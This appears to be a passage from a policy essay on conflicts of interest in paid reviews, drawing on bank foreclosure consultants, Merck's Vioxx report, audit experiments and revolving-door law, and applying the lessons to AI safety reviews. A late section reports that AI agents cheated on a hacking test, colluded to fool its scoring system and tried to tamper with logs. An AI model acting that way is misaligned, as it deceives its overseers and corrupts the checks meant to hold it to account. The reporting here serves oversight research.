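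Nobody has shown that a consultant went easy on a bank to win more work, but consultants had a clear incentive to do so. A PwC partner testified that the vast majority of the firm's consulting had nothing to do with regulators' orders, so banks were worth far more to it as ordinary clients. Promontory had reason to please regulators as well as banks. Konrad Alt, one of its managing directors, had worked at the OCC, and Alt (2013) said in *Written Statement* that the firm had served as an independent consultant "dozens of times". A firm that does this work regularly depends on banks to propose it and officials to approve it. That may encourage it to do competent work, but it also gives it a reason not to embarrass either side.

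In January 2013 the regulators began ending the reviews. The consultants had cost $1.7 billion by August 2012 and expected to need at least $2 billion more, while the OCC estimated that all this work would identify only about $1.2 billion owed to borrowers. Of the 16 servicers then under orders, 15 eventually agreed to pay $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of almost $900 each. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000. Nearly all the servicers' payments were based on broad categories, such as whether the borrower had been in bankruptcy, rather than on whether a consultant had found harm.

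GAO judged the total reasonable, and borrowers as a group probably received more than the reviews would have given them. But people the banks had treated properly also got money, and some who had lost homes through a bank's mistake presumably got too little. EverBank, a small servicer, had finished its initial reviews, so the OCC based EverBank's payments on their findings. EverBank paid more than it would have under the formula the other servicers used.

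Stipano told the senators that the OCC would "take a different approach" if it could start again. Hiring the consultants directly would have required competitive bidding, which the agency had considered too slow. Senator Jack Reed replied that the approach it chose had been slow too.

BP's refinery panel, which also began at a government agency's request, worked much better, partly because it was one team with one set of methods. The foreclosure reviews had 14 teams, each designing its own methods for a client it might want to keep. The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire could end up in the same position. Without a common method, readers won't be able to tell whether a company has few reported problems because its models are safe or because its auditor was undemanding.

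### A former judge's report on Vioxx

Merck sold Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, when a clinical trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Critics have estimated that up to 140,000 Americans had a heart attack or stroke after taking it, and that about a third of them died, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. Merck's board, facing shareholder lawsuits and investigations by two federal agencies, formed a committee of six outside directors to examine how senior managers had behaved. The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge and prosecutor who worked at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton.

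Martin had far more resources than most company reviewers. His team of 14 lawyers and six legal assistants had access to Merck's employees and to millions of pages of documents, according to *In re Vioxx* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2007). The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* reported that they interviewed 115 people and worked more than 53,000 hours over 20 months. The review cost about $22 million. The board published the full 179-page report, with about 1,500 pages of appendices, in September 2006, six weeks after Martin delivered it.

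Martin concluded that there was "no basis" for the claim that senior managers had knowingly endangered patients to protect profits. He also rejected accusations that Merck had rushed the drug to market without necessary tests and that its scientists had ignored warning signs. But the report did find "poor judgment", according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*, and Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006) noted that most of the blame fell on the sales team. The report also found that Merck's researchers had been wrong about why patients were having heart problems.

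That last finding depended heavily on the question the board asked. In a trial completed in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Merck's scientists argued that the gap arose because naproxen protected the heart. William Bowen, who chaired the board's committee, said the board mainly wanted to know whether senior people had knowingly put patients at risk. If they sincerely believed the naproxen explanation, the answer was no, even though the explanation was wrong and patients kept taking a dangerous drug.

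The board needed an answer to Bowen's question because it had to decide whether to take legal action against its executives. Patients and doctors had more reason to ask whether a careful company would have discovered the danger sooner. An AI company could narrow a review in the same way by asking only whether its managers knew a model was dangerous, when it would be more useful to ask whether they had done enough to find out.

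### What the lawsuits brought out

There is a serious case for Martin's conclusion. Several of Merck's top scientists and its former chief executive told him that they or their relatives had taken Vioxx until the day Merck withdrew it. People rarely take a drug that they think will give them a heart attack, so this is better evidence of their beliefs than a denial. Martin's team also read internal documents and drew on testimony from lawsuits and government proceedings, though Pharma Marketing Network objected that he had accepted what Merck's staff told him at face value. The people suing Merck had access to the same material and a strong incentive to find wrongdoing, yet they had won four cases and lost four when the report came out.

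The evidence against Merck is stronger on how it presented its research. Pink Sheet's *Merck's Vioxx Conduct Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm* reports that, before Martin finished, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had concluded that an article it published on the naproxen trial misrepresented heart problems, and that Merck had known of additional cases before publication. Merck replied that these cases had occurred after the trial's cut-off date for counting them. Even if that is true, Merck had information about the risk that the article's readers lacked.

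In 2008 a medical journal published a study by Joseph Ross and colleagues of about 250 documents from the lawsuits. According to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*, the documents suggested that Merck had its own staff draft many early Vioxx papers, including 16 of 20 clinical studies, before outside academics took the main credit. This finding makes the published research look less independent than it was supposed to be, and a reader who knew only that a former judge had praised management's integrity would not have expected it. It doesn't contradict Martin's conclusion, since a company can ghostwrite papers about a drug it believes is safe.

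Martin's independence is also open to question. The $22 million went to his law firm, which had reason to want similar commissions from other boards, although Martin himself had a reputation to protect and may have wanted nothing further from Merck. Jay Gould, a lawyer at another firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the result was unsurprising because "We're not paid to be impartial." One of Martin's colleagues told Claims Journal (2006) that nobody had directly asked the team's members whether they had conflicts of interest involving Merck, because professional ethics required them to volunteer any. Martin acknowledged that cynics might call the report a whitewash, and pointed to its length as evidence that it was not. But length is only evidence of effort, and Promontory's review of 131,000 payments also took effort.

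### Privilege

Outsiders learned what was in Promontory's drafts because a regulator could demand them. Nobody has been able to force the release of Martin's drafts. Patients suing Merck asked for the drafts, interview notes and correspondence behind his report, including records from two public relations firms that Debevoise had hired, but the court in Louisiana refused their request in March 2007.

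The court relied on the work-product doctrine, a legal privilege that keeps material confidential if lawyers prepared it mainly because they expected litigation. The patients argued that the report's real purpose was publicity, noting that Merck had released it less than a week before a Vioxx trial. The judge accepted that good publicity might have been one motive. But he found that the investigation's main purpose was to "aid in possible future litigation", and that publishing the final report did not remove protection from the drafts.

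This finding is in tension with Martin's description of his role. When he began, he said, "Our job is to conduct an investigation and not to defend the ..." according to MM&M's *Merck begins investigation into its handling of Vioxx*. Both can be true, because a board deciding whether to sue its executives also expects litigation. But Merck benefited both from presenting the review to the public as an independent inquiry and from presenting it to the court as legal preparation.

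The protection covered the lawyers' notes and opinions but not the underlying facts, and the judge pointed out that the patients had access to the same employees and company documents as Martin. He would also reconsider if Merck used the report to support its case in court or if Martin testified. Privilege can also encourage companies to investigate, because a company that had to hand every interview note to its opponents might decide not to.

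Even so, privilege prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone softened the report. Martin's drafts may have differed from the final version only in minor edits, or they may have criticized named executives in passages that someone later cut. AI companies that expect to be sued have the same reason as Merck to commission reviews through a law firm, and former judges and prosecutors are the former officials most likely to work at one.

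## Experiments on paid reviewers and on disclosing conflicts of interest

Outsiders never saw John Martin's drafts of the Vioxx report, and even the drafts would not have shown what he would have written for a different client. Experiments come closer to showing this, because researchers can give similar reviewers the same material and change only who hires them, how they are paid or what they must disclose. The main experiments used pollution auditors, accountants, psychologists and students, some of whom worked in conditions much more like those in an AI company's boardroom than others did.

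### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, take samples of air and waste water, and have a laboratory analyse them.

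Many audits were unreliable despite strict formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false readings. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The regulator did not trust the reports and gave most of them only a cursory look.

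The researchers moved a random half of the 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor found; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
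| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a harmful kind of air pollution, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it, where a reading complies without looking suspiciously low. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

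The new system made such false reports 80% less likely but did not end them. Auditors still put 39% of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Part of that gap came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement was at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so other plants had less to fear from an honest audit.

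The most relevant evidence on judging reviewers by reputation comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant under the old system. Better auditors cannot explain the difference, because the same firms did both sets of audits. An outsider who knew only an auditor's name and record could not have told which of its reports to believe.

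The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without checks on their work, auditors could take a higher fee and carry on as before, and checks would do less if auditors still wanted a reputation for leniency to attract clients. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped by itself. Reported pollution at the new-system plants had been falling, but jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began.

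The checks did not need to be frequent. If each reading has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who files ten readings has an 89% chance that the colleges will repeat at least one. The checks also made it harder for a plant to prepare, because the colleges arrived unannounced. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters for the day.

Most of what an AI safety review judges can't be measured the way pollution can. The company's tests for dangerous capabilities come closest, since a second team could rerun a random fifth of them on the same model. But nobody can re-measure a committee's judgement that a risk is acceptable. A board also picks its own committee and could hardly choose directors at random, although someone else could assign the outside auditors. More honest reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants most at risk of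 penalties from the regulator, and an honest report on an AI company may not lead to any penalty.

### Experts who know which side hired them

Many of Gujarat's auditors were making numbers up and presumably knew it. Few retired judges or generals would do that. A more likely danger is that they come to see things the company's way without noticing.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this on psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for American courts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the standard tests for assessing sexually violent offenders, and in return the practitioners agreed to do some paid consulting. Of these, 108 scored the same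 four offenders' files using two of the tests. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The gap was much wider on the more subjective of the two tests, according to the association's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The researchers decided which side each expert worked for, so the bias came from the assignment and not from lawyers choosing experts with convenient views, as can also happen in real cases. Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that people talk about hired guns, "but nobody thinks they're the hired gun".

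Accountants show a smaller version of the same effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five difficult cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company under review had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company's auditors also tended to value its figures more favourably, though that difference could be due to chance.

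The difference of eight percentage points is one extra approval in every twelve or thirteen cases, and it appeared even though the auditors had no real client and nothing to gain from either answer. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a scandal, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

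### Why integrity and training are not enough

If people knew they were favouring a client, they could correct for it when paid to be accurate. Moore and colleagues tested this in two further experiments, using volunteers instead of auditors. In one, volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company and gave a public valuation. They then gave the researchers a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it was close to the average valuation from a panel of neutral experts. Their private valuations were still biased towards their own side. Three dollars is a weak incentive, but the volunteers had no reason to favour their client in private, so they apparently believed what they had said in public.

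Moore and colleagues suggest that this happens through memory. Someone working for a client thinks first of arguments in the client's favour, and those arguments come to mind more easily when they later try to be neutral. Because people are largely unaware of the process, they cannot undo it just by deciding to. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the phrase "moral seduction" for the way professionals can become compromised without realising it.

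Integrity mainly helps people resist temptations they recognise. A conscientious reviewer who asks whether the fee has influenced a finding will sincerely answer no, and will then defend the finding in good faith. Promontory sometimes softened its drafts for Standard Chartered without being asked. It may have done so as a calculated favour, or because its staff had spent years seeing things from banks' point of view.

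Training and experience don't seem to solve the problem either. The forensic experts had just attended a workshop on the tests they then scored with a bias, and the accountants with more years of experience did no better. Moore and colleagues asked some auditors to work out their own figure before seeing the company's, in case it is easier to approve someone else's number than to produce a biased one, but these auditors were no stricter than the others.

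These findings can be reconciled with those from Gujarat, where changing auditors' terms of work made them much more honest, because surprise checks and bonuses work best against errors that an auditor could avoid by trying. Taking the choice of reviewer and the payment away from the company should also reduce unconscious bias, because the reviewer no longer has a client to sympathise with. The Gujarat experiment cannot confirm this because it combined all these reforms.

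A board member of an AI company is in some ways more exposed to bias than the people in these studies. Directors meet with the company's executives for years, while the accountants only read a line saying who had hired them. Much of a safety review also resembles the more subjective of the two forensic tests, because reviewers must judge how much weight to give ambiguous results. But a director, unlike the volunteers, may be legally liable for a bad decision.

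### Advisers with ties to one company or to several

The outside experts who advise the FDA are the closest in seniority to the members of a company's safety committee. They are eminent, work part-time, and judge evidence that a company has prepared about its own product. However, the FDA, not the company, chooses them, and it does not have to take their advice.

Experimenters could not assign financial ties to members of FDA advisory committees, so the evidence comes from their voting records. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined almost 16,000 votes cast by 1,379 members at about 380 meetings over 15 years. Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias, which The Milbank Quarterly (2014), which published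 the study, called surprising.

Dependence on one company may explain this pattern, since an adviser with five clients can risk annoying one of them. Or companies may compete to hire the best specialists, so the advisers with several clients would be those specialists, who are also the most careful voters. An adviser might also work for just one company because they already thought highly of its drugs. Voting records cannot show which explanation is right. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, a later paper, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their finances did.

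The FDA evidence is therefore a reason to ask whether a former official depends on a single AI company, but not a reason to assume that every payment changes a vote. Some ties are also easy to miss. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has given less attention to committee members who represent patients or consumers and are active in organisations that drug companies fund. Similarly, a former official could personally take no money from an AI company but run a research institute that depends on its donations.

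### Disclosure can make advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that the audience can discount what the adviser says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can backfire. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes their experiment in detail.

The 147 participants, all students, had to estimate the value of the coins in six jars, which held an average of $18.16 each. Half were guessers, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the guessers a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. The researchers disclosed the second arrangement to only some of the guessers.

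| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

With disclosure, the suggestions rose by $4. Guessers moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, a change that could have been due to chance. Their errors were larger than those of guessers who received no disclosure.

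Their average guess, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but only because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset this. Even so, individual guesses were further off. The researchers ran a second experiment with the sale prices of real houses, which people estimated better, and found the same pattern among advisers. Those paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 if nobody knew about the incentive, and $255,000 if they had to write out the disclosure by hand.

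Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel that listeners have had fair warning. *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest* (Sah, 2019) repeated the house-price experiment and again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but it found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers less honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms their listeners.

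Disclosure does not always have this effect on advisers. In other experiments, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could make advice more or less biased, depending on whether people thought advisers were supposed to put clients first or look after their own interests. A former judge who thinks of a review as public service might become more careful after declaring a fee, while a consultant who thinks everyone understands how the business works might not.

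The encouraging results on disclosure also call for caution. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Disclosure is less useful against a bias the adviser doesn't know about, which is the kind the forensic experts and accountants seem to have had.

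A former cabinet member who signs a report has more to lose by exaggerating than an anonymous student with a few dollars at stake, so the advisers' behaviour in these experiments may not carry over to safety reviews. Listeners would still have difficulty deciding how much to discount the advice. Someone who hears that a jar holds $24 can at least subtract a few dollars, but there is no obvious amount to subtract from a committee's statement that a model is safe enough to release.

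### What listeners do with a disclosure

Even professional readers may ignore disclosures. In an experiment reported in *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019), telling a journal's reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest made no difference to how they judged the papers. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) found that patients learned something from letters about doctors' ties to industry, but concluded that disclosure "cannot be a panacea" if patients are supposed to allow for bias in their decisions. Patients sometimes treat a doctor's ties to a company as a sign of expertise. A reader who learns that an AI company pays a retired general might similarly conclude that the general knows the company well.

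People can also distrust advice and follow it anyway. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired strangers in Pittsburgh and had one advise the other on which of two prize draws to enter. One draw was clearly better, and 98% of people in an earlier test had preferred it. But some advisers won a prize of their own only if their partner chose the worse one. The share of partners who chose the worse draw rose from 42% when advisers kept quiet about this to 76% when they disclosed it, although disclosure made partners trust the advice less. Partners felt uncomfortable refusing someone who had just told them that refusing would mean the adviser missed out on a prize.

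People felt less pressure to follow the advice if someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or if they could decide in private or change their minds later. The public should therefore feel little of this pressure, since most people read a safety report alone and never meet its author. Directors are much more exposed to it, because they decide together in front of the person who declared the conflict. If a retired official on a safety committee declares a shareholding and then argues for releasing a model, colleagues who object may seem to be accusing the official of greed. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will send that message.

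### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In most of these experiments, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let some advisers choose whether to have one. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only a small corner of it. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure backfired as before, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

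In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a payment for accurate guesses and a potentially larger one for guesses that were far too high. The conflicted deal was chosen by 63% of advisers who would not have to disclose their choice, compared with 33% of those who would. Advisers exaggerated by an average of 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it, and more than twice as many guessers got the answer right with disclosure. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons. Disclosure worked mainly by discouraging advisers from accepting a conflict, since it did not significantly change the advice of those who accepted one.

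A former official negotiating with an AI company is in much the same position as these advisers. The official can refuse shares, or agree not to take other work from the company, but only before signing the contract. Knowing by then that the terms will be public gives the official a reason to ask for better ones. An official who learns this after signing may already own the shares.

In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest was 39% with no disclosure, 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. But the researchers told guessers whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which made silence look suspicious. Companies rarely draw attention to what their announcements leave out. For example, a reader could easily have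 missed that the OpenAI Foundation's announcement left out information about Paul Christiano's finances.

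## Rules and contract terms that protect a reviewer's independence

Most of a reviewer's independence has to come from the contract. The law settles a few of the terms, but US conflict-of-interest law exists mainly to protect the government from people who work for it or used to, and it does little to protect a safety review from the company being reviewed. A former official has the most bargaining power before signing, while the company still wants to use their name.

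### Conflicts of interest in office

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to participate personally and substantially in a government matter that would affect their own finances. The matter must concern particular people or companies, or a distinct group such as one industry, so the law usually does not cover debates about broad policy. It treats the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children, and any organisation the official serves as a director or employee as the official's own. An official who breaks the law can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the violation is wilful. Agencies can waive the rule in writing if they think the interest is too small to affect the official's work.

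Paul Christiano's recusal from government work on OpenAI was probably legally required as well as a sensible precaution. He became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which said when it announced his appointment that it has "a significant equity stake" in the company. A bad result in a government test could reduce the value of that stake. The law is less clear about tests of a rival's model, where any benefit to OpenAI would be indirect, so his promise to stay out of all model evaluations may have gone further than the law required.

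Section 208 applies once an official starts negotiating for a job. Federal ethics rules apply earlier, once the official sends a CV to a possible employer. Both are better than a recusal that starts only when someone accepts a job, but neither covers an official who merely hopes for an offer. Many of the patent examiners who favoured law firms they never joined were presumably only hoping for one.

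### After government

Section 207 of the same title covers people who have left. Its main restrictions are these:

| How long | Who | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently | Anyone who took a personal and substantial part in a matter involving a specific company or person, such as a contract or an investigation | Contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence that matter |
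| Two years | Anyone who was responsible for such a matter in their last year in government, even if others did the work | The same |
| One year | Senior officials | Contact their old agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter |
| Two years | The most senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries | The same, and also contact top officials elsewhere in the executive branch |

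All four bars concern contact with the government. They don't stop a former official from taking a company's money, and they generally allow work behind the scenes, such as advising the company on what to tell its regulator.

Leading a safety review seldom involves the contact with a former agency that the law forbids. The reviewer questions employees, reads documents and reports to the company's board. Uber could therefore hire Christopher Hart in 2018 while his former agency was investigating the company's fatal crash. The law presumably limited what he could say to the agency on Uber's behalf, but not what he could say to Uber. Many review leaders have also been out of office for much longer than any temporary bar lasts. James Baker had left government 12 years before he reviewed safety at BP's refineries, and Samuel Skinner had left more than 20 years before he led Takata's review.

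The law could even hinder a review. A senior official who left CAISI, the government's testing centre, and then reviewed a company's models could not present the findings to CAISI on the company's behalf for a year after leaving, unless an exception applied. One exception covers purely technical information, if the agency agrees to the procedure.

A 2017 law sets a stricter rule for senior military officers. It bars retired generals and admirals from lobbying the Defense Department for one or two years, depending on rank, and from helping others prepare to lobby it. The ban would have covered Paul Nakasone when he joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but it would not have affected his work on the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

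### Rules tied to one company

For two years after an inspector leaves the Federal Aviation Administration, a US rule bars any airline the inspector used to oversee from using that person to represent it before the agency. The airline may still hire the inspector immediately to run its own safety checks.

Banking law goes further by making a senior examiner of a bank wait a year before accepting any pay from that bank, whether as an employee, a director or a consultant. Congress passed this rule in 2004, after the government's lead examiner at Riggs Bank took a job there. Of all these rules, this one would do the most to keep a government tester from going easy on an AI company, because the studies of patent examiners and credit analysts found that they favoured particular future employers rather than industry in general.

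Under British rules, former ministers and the most senior civil servants are supposed to seek advice before taking outside work in the two years after they leave office. They may be advised to delay starting, and are normally advised not to lobby the government until the two years are up. Rishi Sunak went through this process before joining Microsoft and Anthropic. George Osborne did not need to before joining OpenAI because he had left office in 2016.

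Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave the advice, but it had no power to enforce it. The government then abolished the committee and moved cases involving officials to the Civil Service Commission and those involving ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. The government can now ask a former minister who seriously breaks the rules to repay their severance money, though that is a small sum compared with what an AI company can pay.

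### Whether waiting periods work

The best evidence on waiting periods is indirect. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that some federal employees keep their pay just below the threshold for some restrictions, which they would not do if the restrictions had no effect on later industry jobs. But the officials who most want such jobs are also the most likely to avoid the rules. The researchers also estimate that regulators would become slightly more lenient without any limits. This suggests that the current rules do some good, but it doesn't show how much more a longer or broader ban would do.

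A two-year ban seems about right for stopping companies from hiring officials for their contacts, since Emery and Faccio found that former officials brought in extra government contracts only within two years of leaving. By then, a recruit's knowledge of upcoming inspections or tests would also be out of date.

Making testers wait a year before moving to an AI company may leave fewer experts willing to work for the government. Suppose a tester earns $180,000 in government and could earn $600,000 at an AI company. Three years of public service costs that person $1.26 million in lost pay, and a compulsory fourth year before moving would add $420,000. Some people would go straight to industry instead. That would hurt CAISI, which has a budget of only $10 million a year and has already lost staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

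A broad ban would also keep recent government testers from leading company reviews and leave the work to retired generals and diplomats, who know less about the models. The bank examiners' rule would do less damage, since it would let a tester join any company whose models they had not examined. But so few companies build the most advanced models that an experienced tester might have examined models from all of them.

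### Choosing and paying the reviewer

None of these laws specifies who should choose a company's reviewer, what the reviewer may see or who controls the report. Outside evaluators who have worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic had to agree on those terms with the companies. No former official led their reviews, so their experience helps show what the terms can achieve without a famous reviewer.

METR refuses fees to protect its independence. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and it cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. But the companies do give it extensive free use of their models.

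Other evaluators disagree with this approach. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in larger and older industries. Donations might support a few reviews a year, but probably not permanent auditors at six companies. AI companies could instead pay into a central fund and let someone else choose the auditor, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

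METR refuses fees, but it is not wholly independent because it still needs the companies to grant it access. A company might not invite back an evaluator that embarrassed it. So far, Anthropic has not done this to METR. METR published a critical review of one of Anthropic's reports in May 2026, and by August METR's staff were working inside the company with better access than they had expected.

### Tenure and shares

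BP chose the members of the Baker panel but could not remove them. An adviser has much less protection if management can dismiss them at any time or if they hope for a second contract. A single fixed term that the company can neither shorten nor renew would protect a reviewer best.

A reviewer who owns shares in the company under review could lose money by publishing a critical report. Beth Barnes, the head of METR and a former OpenAI employee, wrote on an online forum that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed a secret agreement not to disparage it, though lawyers later advised her that it was unlikely to be enforceable. Such an agreement might make a reviewer hesitate to criticize the company. A company that wants an honest review from a former employee should cancel the agreement in writing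 before the work starts.

SSC members have a conflict of interest that they cannot remove by selling their own shares. They are directors of a charity whose wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's value, so a long delay to an important model could leave the charity with less to give away.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and METR published separate reports on the hacking of Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compared the two. OpenAI's 37-page report covered the whole affair. METR's 91-page report, written with the research group Redwood Research, covered only 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had asked for only that period.

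The outside investigators, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, learned a great deal about the agents in that week. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on any task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days on tricking the scoring system into accepting the results, and tried to tamper with its logs.

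But the review period began on the day OpenAI resumed testing after the server crash, so the investigators did not examine the decision to resume or the advice in June against stopping the test. The independent report therefore mostly covered the models' behavior, and the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of its managers' decisions.

OpenAI was fairly frank about those decisions. In its report, the company admitted that it had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In this case the company's own report was more informative about management than the independent one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated the company's key findings. But OpenAI had hired those advisers, and readers can't know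 whether the company admitted everything it had found.

When the investigators posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, commenters criticised the investigation's limits. One objected that the investigators had analysed the agents' records with an AI model that was itself responsible for some of the bad behaviour. This would be a serious flaw if the model had been inclined to protect the other agents. Another replied that OpenAI had at least been flexible. It had planned for two days of work on its premises but invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data.

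That flexibility depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A better contract would let reviewers extend their own deadline and trace an event back to the decisions that led to it. It should also let them say what the company removed from their report, as METR could. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states near the start that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except what the report marks. METR has since reported gaps in OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents.

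### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In November, OpenAI let in evaluators from four organisations. Safety researchers told NPR that the terms fell far short of the access Sam Altman had promised.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be free to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on Slack. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that its evaluators must tell OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

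OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it had a process for giving them official statements about things they had learned informally. Some limits are reasonable, since the evaluators will see valuable secrets. But the approved list is a serious weakness. OpenAI chooses who is on it, so an employee who knows about an embarrassing problem may not be on it, and employees who aren't can't approach the evaluators in confidence.

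The access is still worth having. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use, though few retired officials who review companies could make much use of such tools without technical help.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

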